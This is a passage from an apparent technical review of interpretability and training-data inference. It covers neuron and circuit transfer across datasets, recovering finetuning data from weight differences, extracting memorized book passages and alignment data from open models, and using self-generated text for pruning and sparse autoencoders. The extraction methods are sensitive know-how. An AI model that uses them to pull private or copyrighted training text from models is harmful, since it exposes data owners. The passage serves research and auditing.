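A description of a neuron can fail to transfer even from one real dataset to another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the final layer of BERT, an early transformer language model. For each neuron, they looked for a pattern in the ten sentences that activated it most. On Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset described dated historical events, and its top sentences from novels described people taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

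Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT neurons using four datasets with 624,712 sentences in total, and asked annotators to look for patterns without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences chosen for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. However, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, even though its weights were the same. Random directions in BERT's activation space produced patterns just as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is weak evidence that a neuron represents one concept.

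Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the narrowness of each dataset. A simple classifier could predict from BERT's activations which dataset a sentence came from, so the datasets occupied different regions of activation space. Because BERT also places similar sentences close together, the ten sentences farthest along almost any direction often resemble each other. In another dataset, the ten sentences farthest along the same direction come from a different cluster.

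Synthesized inputs are likely to cause the same problem, since classifiers can often distinguish them from real ones easily. A pattern found on them may hold only in a region of activation space that real inputs rarely reach. But the BERT result also means we shouldn't expect perfect agreement between findings on synthesized and real inputs. If two real datasets lead to different descriptions of a neuron, a third description from synthesized inputs does not by itself show that synthesis has failed.

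### Circuits found on different inputs

Researchers who study more than one unit often look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that produces a particular behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how they do this. They choose a dataset and a measure of the behaviour, then replace activations with those from an altered input, a technique called activation patching, and see how much the behaviour changes. The paper automates the search for connections that matter. In GPT-2 Small, a language model with 32,000 connections between components, its algorithm kept 68 for a task that involves comparing two numbers.

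The choice of dataset can greatly affect which circuit a method finds. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that circuits found by one common method change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts. Finding a different circuit on synthesized inputs than on real data may therefore be only weak evidence that the mechanism doesn't hold on real data.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that such differences can be misleading. They gave language models sequences such as "A B C D … A B C", where the correct next token is D. They kept the task the same but drew the tokens from four bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a mixed control. Three searches for each condition in each of five models produced 75 circuits.

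Circuits from different bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found in only one band generally helped on the others too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also produced different circuits that worked equally well. Makou and colleagues conclude that the algorithm picks one of many interchangeable circuits, so a different list of connections is not evidence of a different mechanism.

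They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized answer after another. Removing components confirmed that six of these networks used different groups of components for the two rules, and the circuit tests detected the difference.

If a network has several interchangeable routes, we can't require a search to return the same components every time, so we should apply the first condition for transfer less strictly. We learn more by finding a circuit on one kind of input and testing it on the other.

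A brief search of the preprint literature found no study that compares a network's mechanisms on inputs recovered from it and on real data, though one may exist. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models* (2025) comes closest. It compares how image generators process synthetic images and photographs of celebrities' faces, and reports that attention heads for edges performed about equally on both, while circuits for higher-level features transferred less well. But its synthetic images came from a drawing procedure, so the results don't show whether inputs recovered from a network activate that network's usual mechanisms.

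### An experiment that would decide it

A direct test needs a network with available training data, such as an ImageNet classifier, and a narrow behaviour, such as telling cats from dogs. Researchers would search for circuits separately on several sets of images.

| Images used to find the circuit | Reason for including them |
|---|---|
| Two separate samples of training images | To measure how much circuits vary on real data |
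| Photographs from another collection | To see whether any photographs would do |
| Inversion with saved statistics | To test DeepInversion's images |
| Inversion without saved statistics | To test what the weights and a simple prior can supply |
| Noise with the same pixel mean and variance | To find the score that poor inputs can achieve |

Each set should have the same number of images and the same share of cats. Researchers should also compare images that the network classifies with similar confidence, since synthesized images tend to be too easy. They should repeat every search several times and test every circuit on new images from every set, without finetuning. A circuit found on set A and tested on set B could receive the score

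T(A→B) = (circuit's accuracy on B − guessing) / (full network's accuracy on B − guessing)

For example, suppose the full network is 90% accurate on new photographs of cats and dogs, where guessing gives 50%. A circuit found on other photographs that is 88% accurate keeps 38 of the 40 points above guessing, so its score is 0.95. A circuit found on synthesized images would transfer almost as well if it was 86% accurate, a score of 0.90. If it was only 60% accurate, its score would be 0.25. If that circuit still scored high on new synthesized images, this would show that it was specific to synthesized images. Researchers should decide before the experiment how far below the real-data circuit's score a circuit can fall and still count as transferring.

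Two technical choices could distort the comparison. Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of every selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 points. The test should therefore keep only the selected connections. Researchers must also replace the activations they remove, often with an average. Averaging over photographs would give circuits found on synthesized images information from real data, so those circuits should use averages over synthesized images.

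A high score would show that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, but the second condition also requires removing the circuit from the full network and comparing how much the behaviour degrades on synthesized images and on photographs. To test the third condition, one group of researchers could describe the circuit using only synthesized images, and a second group could use that description to predict the circuit's activations on photographs. The second group would then compare the accuracy of these predictions with that of predictions made from descriptions based on photographs.

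The test also needs to be tried on networks where the answer is known. A network trained to use two separate routes, like those of Makou and colleagues, would show whether the test can detect a failure to transfer. The altered networks of Geirhos and colleagues would be another useful check, since they were designed to process synthesized images differently from real ones.

One behaviour may involve several mechanisms, so *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) groups examples that the network seems to process in similar ways, then searches for a circuit in each group. This would help here because an average score can hide a missing mechanism. If hairless cats make up 1% of the cat photographs and none of the synthesized images, a circuit found on the synthesized images could fail on every hairless cat and still score almost as well as one found on photographs.

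## Estimating what a language model was trained on from its weights

Image inversion improves a picture by changing each pixel slightly. This doesn't work directly for text, which consists of tokens (words or parts of words) from a fixed list, with no token partway between "cat" and "dog". To learn about a language model's training data, researchers instead select existing text that could stand in for it, estimate what share of it came from each source, or get the model to reproduce passages it memorized.

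These methods need very different amounts of information from the weights. Picking one passage out of a million candidates takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Writing out a 50-token passage from a 128,000-token vocabulary without candidates takes up to 850 bits, though usually far fewer, since most sequences of tokens are nonsense. Recognition means choosing among candidates, and recovery means producing the text or a description of it without them. In recognition, the candidates act as the prior, as they did when attackers of small networks already had a collection that included the training images.

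Finetuning data are easier to study than pretraining data. Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, then finetune it on a smaller dataset, for example to make it follow instructions. They often publish the weights from both stages, and the difference between the two sets of weights comes from finetuning alone.

### Selecting text that would explain the finetuning

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, while its finetuning data may take up less than 1 gigabyte. The paper's method, SELECT, looks for text that would move the original weights θ₀ towards the finetuned weights θ_f. The analyst also needs a large collection of candidate text and a rough knowledge of how the developers trained the model.

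As in the small networks described earlier, each training step adds up contributions from individual examples. A candidate x would contribute −∇ℓ(x; θ₀), where ℓ is the loss, so we can score it by

−∇ℓ(x; θ₀) · (θ_f − θ₀)

The score is high if training on x would move the weights in the direction that finetuning moved them.

Simply taking the candidates with the highest scores tends to produce near-copies. Suppose a model has two weights and finetuning moved them in the direction (1, 1). Two reports of the same football match each contribute (4, 1) and score 5, while an article about an election contributes (1, 3) and scores 4. The two football reports add up to (8, 2), which is 31° away from the right direction. One football report and the election article add up to (5, 4), which is only 6° away. Morris and colleagues therefore look for a set whose total points the right way. (Their printed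 objective just adds up the individual scores, which would favour the football reports, so the method must compare directions to work as they describe.)

For a text classifier, the procedure has four steps:

1. Use the finetuned model to label every candidate passage.
2. Create intermediate models by averaging θ₀ and θ_f in different proportions, because a passage's gradient changes during training.
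3. Compute each passage's gradient for the last layer only, and compress it to 4,096 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves dot products.
4. Add passages to the selection one at a time.

Morris and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019, on 10,000 examples from each of three datasets. They then selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new model on the selected passages. The table gives the new model's accuracy.

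| Finetuning data | Classes | Random passages | SELECT | Real finetuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 65.62% | 80.05% | 88.32% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 40.15% | 59.91% | 88.01% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 55.21% | 63.79% | 80.87% |

SELECT closed almost two thirds of the accuracy gap between training on random passages and training on the real data on AG News, but only about a third on IMDB. Even models trained on random passages scored far above chance on AG News, because the finetuned model had labelled the passages, as a teacher does in distillation. Some of SELECT's accuracy therefore comes from the labels rather than the choice of text.

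The selected text also resembled the real data much less than one would expect from these accuracies. Morris and colleagues measured the optimal transport distance, which is the average distance that the sentence embeddings in one set would have to move to match those in another. On AG News, the distance from the real data was 1.11 for random passages and 1.07 for the passages SELECT chose. In a separate check of the measure, the distance fell to 0.685 when they replaced all the selected passages with real training examples.

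The result depends heavily on the candidate passages. The new classifier was 81.8% accurate when Morris and colleagues drew the candidates from AG News itself, 79.2% accurate with Wikipedia passages, and only 36.3% accurate with film reviews. Researchers can use the weights to rank the passages in a collection, but not to add news stories that it lacks.

Morris and colleagues also tried SELECT on Llama 3.2 models finetuned to predict ordinary web text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better and equals 1 for perfect prediction. With the 3-billion-parameter model, random passages gave 3.31, SELECT 2.30 and the real data 2.01. With the 1-billion-parameter model, SELECT gave 2.61 and choosing the candidates with the lowest perplexity gave 2.63, so the gradients added almost nothing. For both models, the methods were indistinguishable on the similarity measures.

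### Estimating the shares of known domains

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference in weights to estimate what proportion of the finetuning data came from each of several domains. The analyst needs both sets of weights, a list of candidate domains, and labelled examples of each domain from the same source as the finetuning data.

WARP first creates 15 intermediate models between θ₀ and θ_f. At each intermediate model θ_t, every labelled example x gets the score

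−∇ℓ(x; θ_t) · (θ_f − θ_t) / ‖θ_f − θ_t‖

which measures how far training on x would move the model along the rest of the route. Huang and colleagues rescale the scores at each point to run from 0 to 1, then average them within each domain. Four domains would give a table of 60 numbers.

The simple version of WARP averages each domain's 15 numbers and uses a softmax to turn the averages into proportions. The more accurate version trains a small neural network to predict the proportions from the whole table. To train it, Huang and colleagues had to finetune other copies of the base model on datasets whose proportions they knew.

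They tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2 Small, treating the classes of four datasets as domains: the 3 classes of SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), 4 news topics from AG News, 5 levels of sentiment in Yelp reviews and 10 topics from Yahoo. For each model and dataset, they finetuned 40 copies on 5,000 examples each, mixing the domains in varying proportions. They trained the predictor on 32 copies and tested it on the other 8, rotating until they had tested it on all 40.

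The mean absolute error is the average absolute difference between the true and estimated shares. If the true shares are 60%, 30% and 10% and the estimates are 50%, 30% and 20%, the error is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.067. The table shows the error averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference on each example | 0.063 | 0.141 |
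| WARP, simple version | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, trained predictor | 0.046 | 0.104 |
| Trained predictor with real intermediate checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |

The simulated checkpoints worked better than the real ones, perhaps because real training follows a noisier path. Results also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Membership inference, which here measures how much finetuning reduced the loss on each labelled example, was more accurate than the trained predictor on two of the four datasets for each model. On GPT-2 Small with the ten Yahoo topics, the predictor's error was 0.064, only slightly better than the 0.069 from guessing equal shares.

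WARP estimates the class frequencies that balanced inversion hid in the earlier two-hospital example. With an error of a few percentage points, it could still distinguish a training set with 1% tumours from one with 50%, although the analyst would need labelled scans to make the estimate. The analyst must also list every domain, because WARP always divides 100% among the listed domains. Huang and colleagues have not yet tested the method on large language models, which go through several stages of training on dozens of domains.

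### Traces of finetuning on unrelated text

An analyst can sometimes identify the topic of finetuning without a list of possible topics. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a model before and after finetuning. They subtracted the original model's activations in a middle layer from the finetuned model's, then averaged the differences across samples at each of the first five token positions.

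They interpreted these average differences in two ways. First, they inserted a difference into the model's activations on a short prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted. Second, they added it to the activations while the model answered unrelated questions. For a model finetuned on false facts about baking cakes, the first method produced words such as "culinary", and the second made the model answer a request for a joke with text resembling a baking manual.

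Minder and colleagues gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 finetuned models had learned. GPT-5 could also send five prompts to the models before and after finetuning. It identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases, compared with 39% when it had no activation results but could send 50 prompts. It was much less successful with details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models.

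One of the models had acquired a preference for cats by training on sequences of numbers. The activation differences pointed to cats, and GPT-5 concluded that the model had been finetuned on "cat- and pet-centered content". The answer received full marks for identifying the preference, even though the training text contained only numbers. Activation differences can therefore show what a model learned without showing what its training data looked like.

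Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting. If every finetuning document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by favoring cakes even at the start of an unrelated text. Removing the average difference from the activations made predictions worse on the finetuning data, but in two of the three models tested it improved predictions on ordinary text. When they mixed the finetuning documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify even the topic. Broad finetuning, of the kind that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, left little or no trace.

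### Extracting memorized passages

Memorized text can reveal the exact wording of training data, and testing for it doesn't require the original weights. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers used for training. They took passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

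p = Π_t P(token t | all earlier tokens)

where Π multiplies the probabilities of the last 50 tokens. Even if the model gives each of them a probability of 90%, p is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if p was at least 0.1%.

To check for false positives, researchers tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. In one 2025 novel, no passage had a probability above one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. A probability of 0.1% is therefore very strong evidence that a passage was in the training data.

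Failing to extract a text from a model does not show that the text was absent from its training data, because models do not memorize most of what they are trained on. The table shows, for three models, how much of two books was covered by 50-token continuations that the model assigns a probability of at least 1%. All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both books.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
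|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Llama 3.1 70B memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, but it memorized *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that Cooper and colleagues could generate almost the whole book from its first few words. An analyst who sampled only memorized text would recover a share of *Harry Potter* about 240 times as large as the share of *Sandman Slim*.

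This bias arises partly because models memorize repeated text more easily. Phi 4's developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but it could still complete passages from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama that one such book quoted, probably because they appeared elsewhere in its training data. Memorized text therefore overrepresents famous books, quotations and boilerplate. The attacks on small image classifiers were instead biased towards the examples that the network classified least confidently.

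Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, extracted finetuning data without giving the model any of its text. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's messages from the replies, and developers typically introduce these markers during finetuning. Barbero and colleagues gave OLMo 2 13B only the marker that opens a user's message, and the model wrote both a question and an answer. They repeated this a million times and compared the results with the 939,000 examples in one published stage of the model's finetuning data.

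Very few samples matched a training example almost word for word, but many had nearly the same meaning as one, according to an embedding model. In one case, OLMo 2 reproduced an arithmetic question and its answer but changed the incorrect answer choices. Barbero and colleagues count such samples as memorized, and estimate that comparing characters would miss at least nine tenths of the extractable data. Their looser definition makes it harder to tell whether a model memorized an example or learned to write questions of the same kind. One could separate the two by comparing the samples with similar questions that the developers had kept out of training.

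Coverage was uneven here too, with OLMo 2 more likely to reproduce an example if the finetuning data contained several versions of it or if similar text had appeared earlier in training. Barbero and colleagues then finetuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 generated examples that they had filtered with Gemini 2.5. On most benchmarks, the resulting model performed about as well as one finetuned on the real data, but it scored 50.28% for following precise instructions, compared with 66.17% for the other model. They suspect that the generated data contained too few examples of such instructions.

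### Pretraining without a starting point

Pretraining starts from random weights, which developers rarely publish. Without them, an analyst cannot calculate the change in weights that SELECT and WARP use, or compare activations before and after training. Cooper and colleagues' test still works, but only on passages the analyst already has. Other researchers have looked for information about the training data in the vectors that a model stores for each token in its vocabulary.

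Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, measured the length of each token's vector in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. About 936 vectors were unusually short, which suggests that their tokens never occurred in training. Such a token gets no useful updates, while weight decay keeps shrinking its vector. If weight decay shrinks a vector by 0.01% at each step, for example, its length halves in about 6,900 steps. However, these are reserved special tokens and certain isolated bytes, so their absence reveals little about what OpenAI chose to include.

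Some of the longest vectors belonged to phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites. The vocabulary alone doesn't show that the model trained on these phrases, because developers choose the vocabulary beforehand and may use different text for it. Finke therefore asked gpt-oss and GPT-5, which share a vocabulary, to translate them. A model receives each phrase as a single token, without its characters, so a correct translation suggests that the token appeared in its training data. The models translated some phrases correctly but failed on many others. This test is membership inference for individual phrases, and it doesn't reveal how common they were in the training data or where they came from.

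Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, looked for groups of tokens in the output matrix W, which turns a model's final activation vector into a score for every token. The method uses singular value decomposition,

W = USVᵀ

which breaks the matrix into separate directions. Each column of V is a direction in the activation vector, the matching column of U lists how much that direction raises or lowers each token's score, and S gives its overall strength. Miyashita took the 30 strongest directions in three models and listed the 20 tokens that each direction raised most.

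In Gemma-2-2B, the most coherent list contained old English spellings with the long s, such as "myſelf". Miyashita infers that Google trained the model on a lot of text from before the nineteenth century. The lists were almost identical before and after finetuning, so finetuning did not create them. But these spellings must also have been in the text used to choose the vocabulary, and their vectors might be similar because the model rarely saw them, so training hardly separated them. The pattern could therefore reflect either a lot of old text or very little. Each list also shows only one end of a direction, because reversing the signs of matching columns in U and V leaves W unchanged but puts the tokens from the other end at the top.

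### Recovery compared with recognition

| Method | Needed besides the final weights | What the analyst gets |
|---|---|---|
| SELECT | Original weights, training details, a text collection | Recognition of useful passages in the collection |
| WARP | Original weights, labelled examples of every domain, and other finetuned models for the best results | Estimated shares of domains already on a list |
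| Activation differences | Original weights, unrelated text | Recovery of a narrow topic or learned preference |
| Probability of a continuation | The passage to test | Recognition of memorized passages |
| Generating from a chat marker or opening words | The prompt, and real data to confirm matches | Recovery of some examples, with a bias towards repeated text |
| Token vectors and output directions | The vocabulary | Recognition of some tokens, and loose clues about sources |

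None of these methods recovers the complete training distribution. Recognition may still be enough when developers used public text, because the analyst can collect much of the same text and use the weights to estimate which parts were in the training data. Recognition is least useful for private data such as hospital notes, which no public collection contains. Generation could recover some of those notes, but without the originals the analyst could not easily tell a real note from a plausible fake.

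## Self-generated text as a substitute for pretraining data

Many analyses of a language model need ordinary text but no particular document, so the model can write the text itself. This doesn't require the search and prior needed to find suitable images for a classifier, because a language model is already trained to generate text.

### Why a language model needs no inversion

Cooper and colleagues calculated the probability of a continuation by multiplying a model's predictions for successive tokens. The same product gives the probability p(x) of a whole text x if the predictions begin from the start token, a special token that developers commonly put before each document. If the model gives "The" a 5% chance of coming first and "cat" a 0.2% chance of coming next, then a text has a 0.01% chance of beginning with "The cat" under the model.

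Pretraining lowers the average of −log p(x) over the training text. For text drawn from the training distribution q, this average equals

H(q) + KL(q, p)

where H(q) is the entropy of the text, which does not depend on the model. Lowering the loss therefore brings p closer to q. A classifier's implied density could change without affecting its loss, but a language model has no such freedom. Its probabilities for all possible texts add up to 1, so it can only make one text more likely by making others less likely, and both changes affect the loss.

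A model with nearly perfect loss can still write nonsense or underrepresent rare subjects. Suppose a model wrote nonsense a tenth of the time and otherwise sampled exactly from q. Anyone reading its samples would notice, but its loss would be only −log 0.9, or about 0.105, above the minimum per text, which is 0.0002 per token for a text of 500 tokens. Suppose instead that the model wrote a tenth as often as it should about an obscure subject found in one training document in a million. This would raise the average loss by about 0.0000014 per text and be almost impossible to detect.

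### Sampling from the start token

To draw a sample, an analyst gives the model only the start token, picks the next token at random according to the predicted probabilities, appends it and repeats. The sample ends at an end token or a length limit. Each sample is an independent draw from p, although a few may reproduce memorized passages.

People who want polished text usually alter the probabilities. The most common setting is the temperature t, which divides the logits u before the softmax:

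P(i) = exp(u_i/t) / Σ_j exp(u_j/t)

If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature t = 1, they have 98.8% and 1.2% at t = 0.5, and 75% and 25% at t = 2. These changes compound over a text, so a passage that requires choosing the less likely token ten times is more than a billion times rarer at t = 0.5 than at t = 1.

Truncation prevents unlikely tokens from being sampled. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. With k = 50, at most 50 different tokens can begin a sample. Sampling from the model's own distribution therefore requires a temperature of 1 and no truncation. Some models truncate by default, so Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) switched off top-k sampling in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*.

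Post-training changes a model's output distribution in a way that no sampling setting can undo. Finetuning on conversations fits the model to a different dataset, and reinforcement learning then raises the probability of highly rated replies without fitting any dataset. Samples from a chat model therefore represent its pretraining text poorly, although Barbero and colleagues used them to recover finetuning examples. It is better to sample from the model before post-training, if the developers also published that version.

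### Self-calibration for quantization and pruning

Engineers who compress a language model usually run a small amount of text, called calibration data, through it. Wanda, a pruning method, scores each weight by its size multiplied by the size of the activations it acts on. It would delete a weight of 0.8 before a weight of 0.5 if the second weight's activations were twice as large. The activations depend on the text, so the choice of text affects which weights Wanda keeps.

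Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024), in *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, generated calibration text from the model being compressed. They hoped it would resemble the pretraining data, which developers rarely release. Only two of the six open-weight models they list had open training data. They made 128 examples of 2,048 tokens each, joining samples when one was too short, and repeated the process five times.

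Williams and colleagues added a constraint when sampling from the start token in Gemma, Mistral and Llama. These models had trained on many languages, but the tests and comparison data were in English, so the researchers restricted the first generated token to a list of common English words. Part of the match with English text therefore came from this restriction.

The table shows average accuracy on about ten standard language tasks after SparseGPT, another pruning method, removed half of the weights. C4 is a large collection of web pages and the usual choice for calibration.

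| Model | Before pruning | Random tokens | C4 | Self-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 60.7% | 43.4% | 49.7% | 50.8% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 65.8% | 50.1% | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| OPT 6.7B | 57.4% | 47.7% | 52.8% | 52.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4% | 53.0% | 57.3% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 47.3% | 54.8% | 53.8% |

Self-generated text was about as good as C4 and much better than random tokens. Its largest advantage was on Phi-2, where 16 self-generated examples did slightly better than 128 examples from C4. Phi-2's training data included a large amount of text written by GPT-3.5. C4 is probably an especially poor match for that data, so the result fits the idea that a model's own text resembles what it was trained on.

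Quantization to 4 bits was less sensitive to the calibration text than pruning was. With AWQ, Gemma 2B's accuracy differed by only 0.6 points between the best and worst calibration data, compared with 7.5 points when pruning with SparseGPT. Mistral quantized with GPTQ scored 65.9% when calibrated on self-generated text and 66.0% on random tokens. Quantization is therefore a weak test of the self-generated text, as it was of ZeroQ's images.

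Williams and colleagues also tested temperatures that changed over the first ten tokens on Gemma 2B and Phi-2. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 came within half a point of the best setting, while low temperatures throughout gave substantially lower accuracy. The self-generated text was less varied than real text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the self-generated calibration sets contained 15% of the vocabulary, compared with 18% for C4 and 16% for Wikipedia articles, and a smaller share of their short phrases were unique. This may be a handicap, because Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026) found in *Frequency Matters* that choosing calibration text for its varied vocabulary gave better pruned models than choosing it at random.

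The differences are larger under harsher pruning. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, removed 60% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with SparseGPT and measured the percentage of its original score that the model kept on four kinds of task.

| Calibration text | General | Common sense | Code | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
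| Wikipedia | 56.4 | 82.0 | 7.1 | 18.6 | 41.0 |
| Self-generated, as in Williams and colleagues | 57.2 | 84.0 | 26.4 | 19.0 | 46.7 |
| MetaMath (maths problems) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| Equal mix of four kinds of real text | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 |
| Self-generated, prompted by kind | 56.1 | 85.5 | 47.3 | 39.4 | 57.1 |

Self-generated text preserved far more coding ability than C4, presumably because the model generates some code even without being prompted to. But it scored 12 points lower than the equal mix. Even a perfect sample of the pretraining data might have scored lower than the equal mix, because 128 examples in their natural proportions may contain very little maths.

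In the last row, Xu and colleagues prompted the model to write each kind of text and selected examples that added new phrases. This nearly matched the real mix on Llama and beat it on Qwen2.5-7B by 75.8 to 74.0. They describe the method as needing only the model and a list of the abilities to be tested. However, it also keeps only examples whose perplexity falls within limits they derived from real datasets.

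### FaithfulSAE

Compression only needs text that exercises the right weights. Cho and five colleagues at University College London used self-generated text for interpretation itself, by training sparse autoencoders on it. A sparse autoencoder converts one of the model's activation vectors h into a longer list z that is mostly zeros, then rebuilds h from the list:

z = TopK(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

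TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W_e and W_d and the constants b_e and b_d to make ĥ close to h. Each entry of z is called a feature, and the matching column of W_d is its direction in activation space. Researchers hope that each feature, unlike many single neurons, stands for one recognizable thing, such as legal language. To check this, they need activations from millions of tokens of text.

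The text used to train sparse autoencoders usually comes from the web. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *FaithfulSAE* that web text may include material the model never learned to handle, in which case the autoencoder could learn features of the dataset instead of features of the model. They therefore sampled about 100 million tokens from each of several models, beginning with the start token, and trained autoencoders with between 12,288 and 18,432 features on this text.

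Two autoencoders trained on the same activations often learn different features if their weights start from different random values. If the features belong to the model, both autoencoders should find them. To measure this agreement, Cho and colleagues paired the features of two autoencoders one to one and calculated the share of pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They first tested the two Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, a public text collection, and never finetuned to follow instructions.

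| Text used to train the autoencoders | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 0.7145 | 0.2911 |
| Text from the other Pythia model | 0.6887 | 0.2288 |
| Alpaca | 0.7138 | 0.2231 |
| Open-Instruct | 0.7134 | 0.2210 |
| FLAN | 0.6113 | 0.1283 |

Self-generated text gave the highest agreement on both models, but on the smaller one it led Alpaca and Open-Instruct by only about 0.001. Each figure also comes from a single pair of autoencoders.

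The second row makes it hard to explain the advantage by resemblance to the pretraining data. Both Pythia models were trained on the Pile, so text from either one approximates the same distribution. Yet text from the other model did about as well as Alpaca on the larger model and worse on the smaller one. Either agreement depends on peculiarities of a model's own writing, or many of these differences are noise.

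Web text was a stronger competitor than instructions. FineWeb is a filtered collection of web pages.

| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.5258 | 0.5405 | 0.5209 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 0.5517 | 0.5778 | 0.5789 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.3881 | 0.3889 | 0.4229 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 0.1835 | 0.2222 | 0.2248 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.0914 | 0.1066 | 0.0936 |

Cho and colleagues write that web text gave higher agreement for every model, but in their table GPT-2's own text did slightly better than FineWeb. They suggest that web collections are varied enough to cover what these models know, and that the extra material does no harm. In suggesting this, they give up much of the original argument against web text.

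Agreement might rise with a larger sample. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained autoencoders on 5 million to 500 million tokens. Reconstruction quality often levelled off early, but features kept becoming more reproducible with more data.

Cho and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the rebuilt activations ĥ to see how much useful information survived. Across six models and three tasks, the autoencoders trained on self-generated text did best in 12 of 18 cases, but most of the margins were small, and one was only 0.01 percentage points. Average accuracy was practically equal, at 81.0% with self-generated text, 80.9% with FineWeb and 80.8% with the Pile.

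Cho and colleagues call a feature fake if it is active on more than 10% of random token sequences. Self-generated text produced fewer fake features in five of seven models. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, 0.42% of the 16,384 features were fake (about 68), compared with 0.53% for the Pile (about 88) and 0.55% for FineWeb (about 90). Some of these features may be mislabeled, because a feature that is active on random tokens could represent something real, such as the fact that a text makes no sense.

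The two exceptions were the Pythia models, where FineWeb gave the fewest fake features. These models allow the cleanest comparison because they were trained on the Pile. On Pythia 1.4B, self-generated text and the Pile tied on fake features, and self-generated text did better on all three probe tasks. On Pythia 2.8B, the Pile gave fewer fake features and did better on two of the three tasks. By these measures, the model's own text was a reasonable replacement for its training data. Cho and colleagues did not check whether people could interpret the individual features or test chat or reasoning models.

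### What 100 million tokens leave out

Together, the samples used most of each model's vocabulary, from 93% for Gemma 2B to nearly 100% for GPT-2, but their first tokens were much less varied. Only 0.40% of Gemma's 256,000 tokens, or about 1,000, began a sample, compared with 8% to 10% for the LLaMA models and 21% for GPT-2.

Few tokens are plausible at the start of a document, so a narrow set of openings is not necessarily a mistake. But Gemma's openings also differed considerably from the model's own predictions, with a KL divergence of 2.24. Cho and colleagues attribute such gaps to limited sampling, but this seems unlikely for Gemma. If the samples were 1,024 tokens long, the length used to train its autoencoders, there were about 118,000 of them. Under a standard estimate, the chance that another sample would begin with a token not already seen as an opening is at most the number of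 different openings divided by the number of samples, which is under 1%. The sampling settings may have favoured common openings.

Cho and colleagues suspect that self-generated text gave lower agreement between seeds than web text because its openings were less varied. Their results give little support to this, since Gemma's text had by far the least varied openings and its agreement nearly matched the Pile's. They suggest choosing the first token more evenly or raising the temperature, either of which would add variety by departing from the model's own distribution.

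Exact sampling has a more basic limit. In sequences of 512 tokens, 100 million tokens make about 195,000 sequences. If some kind of content occurs in one sequence per million, the probability that the sample contains none of it is

(1 − 0.000001)^195,000 ≈ 0.82

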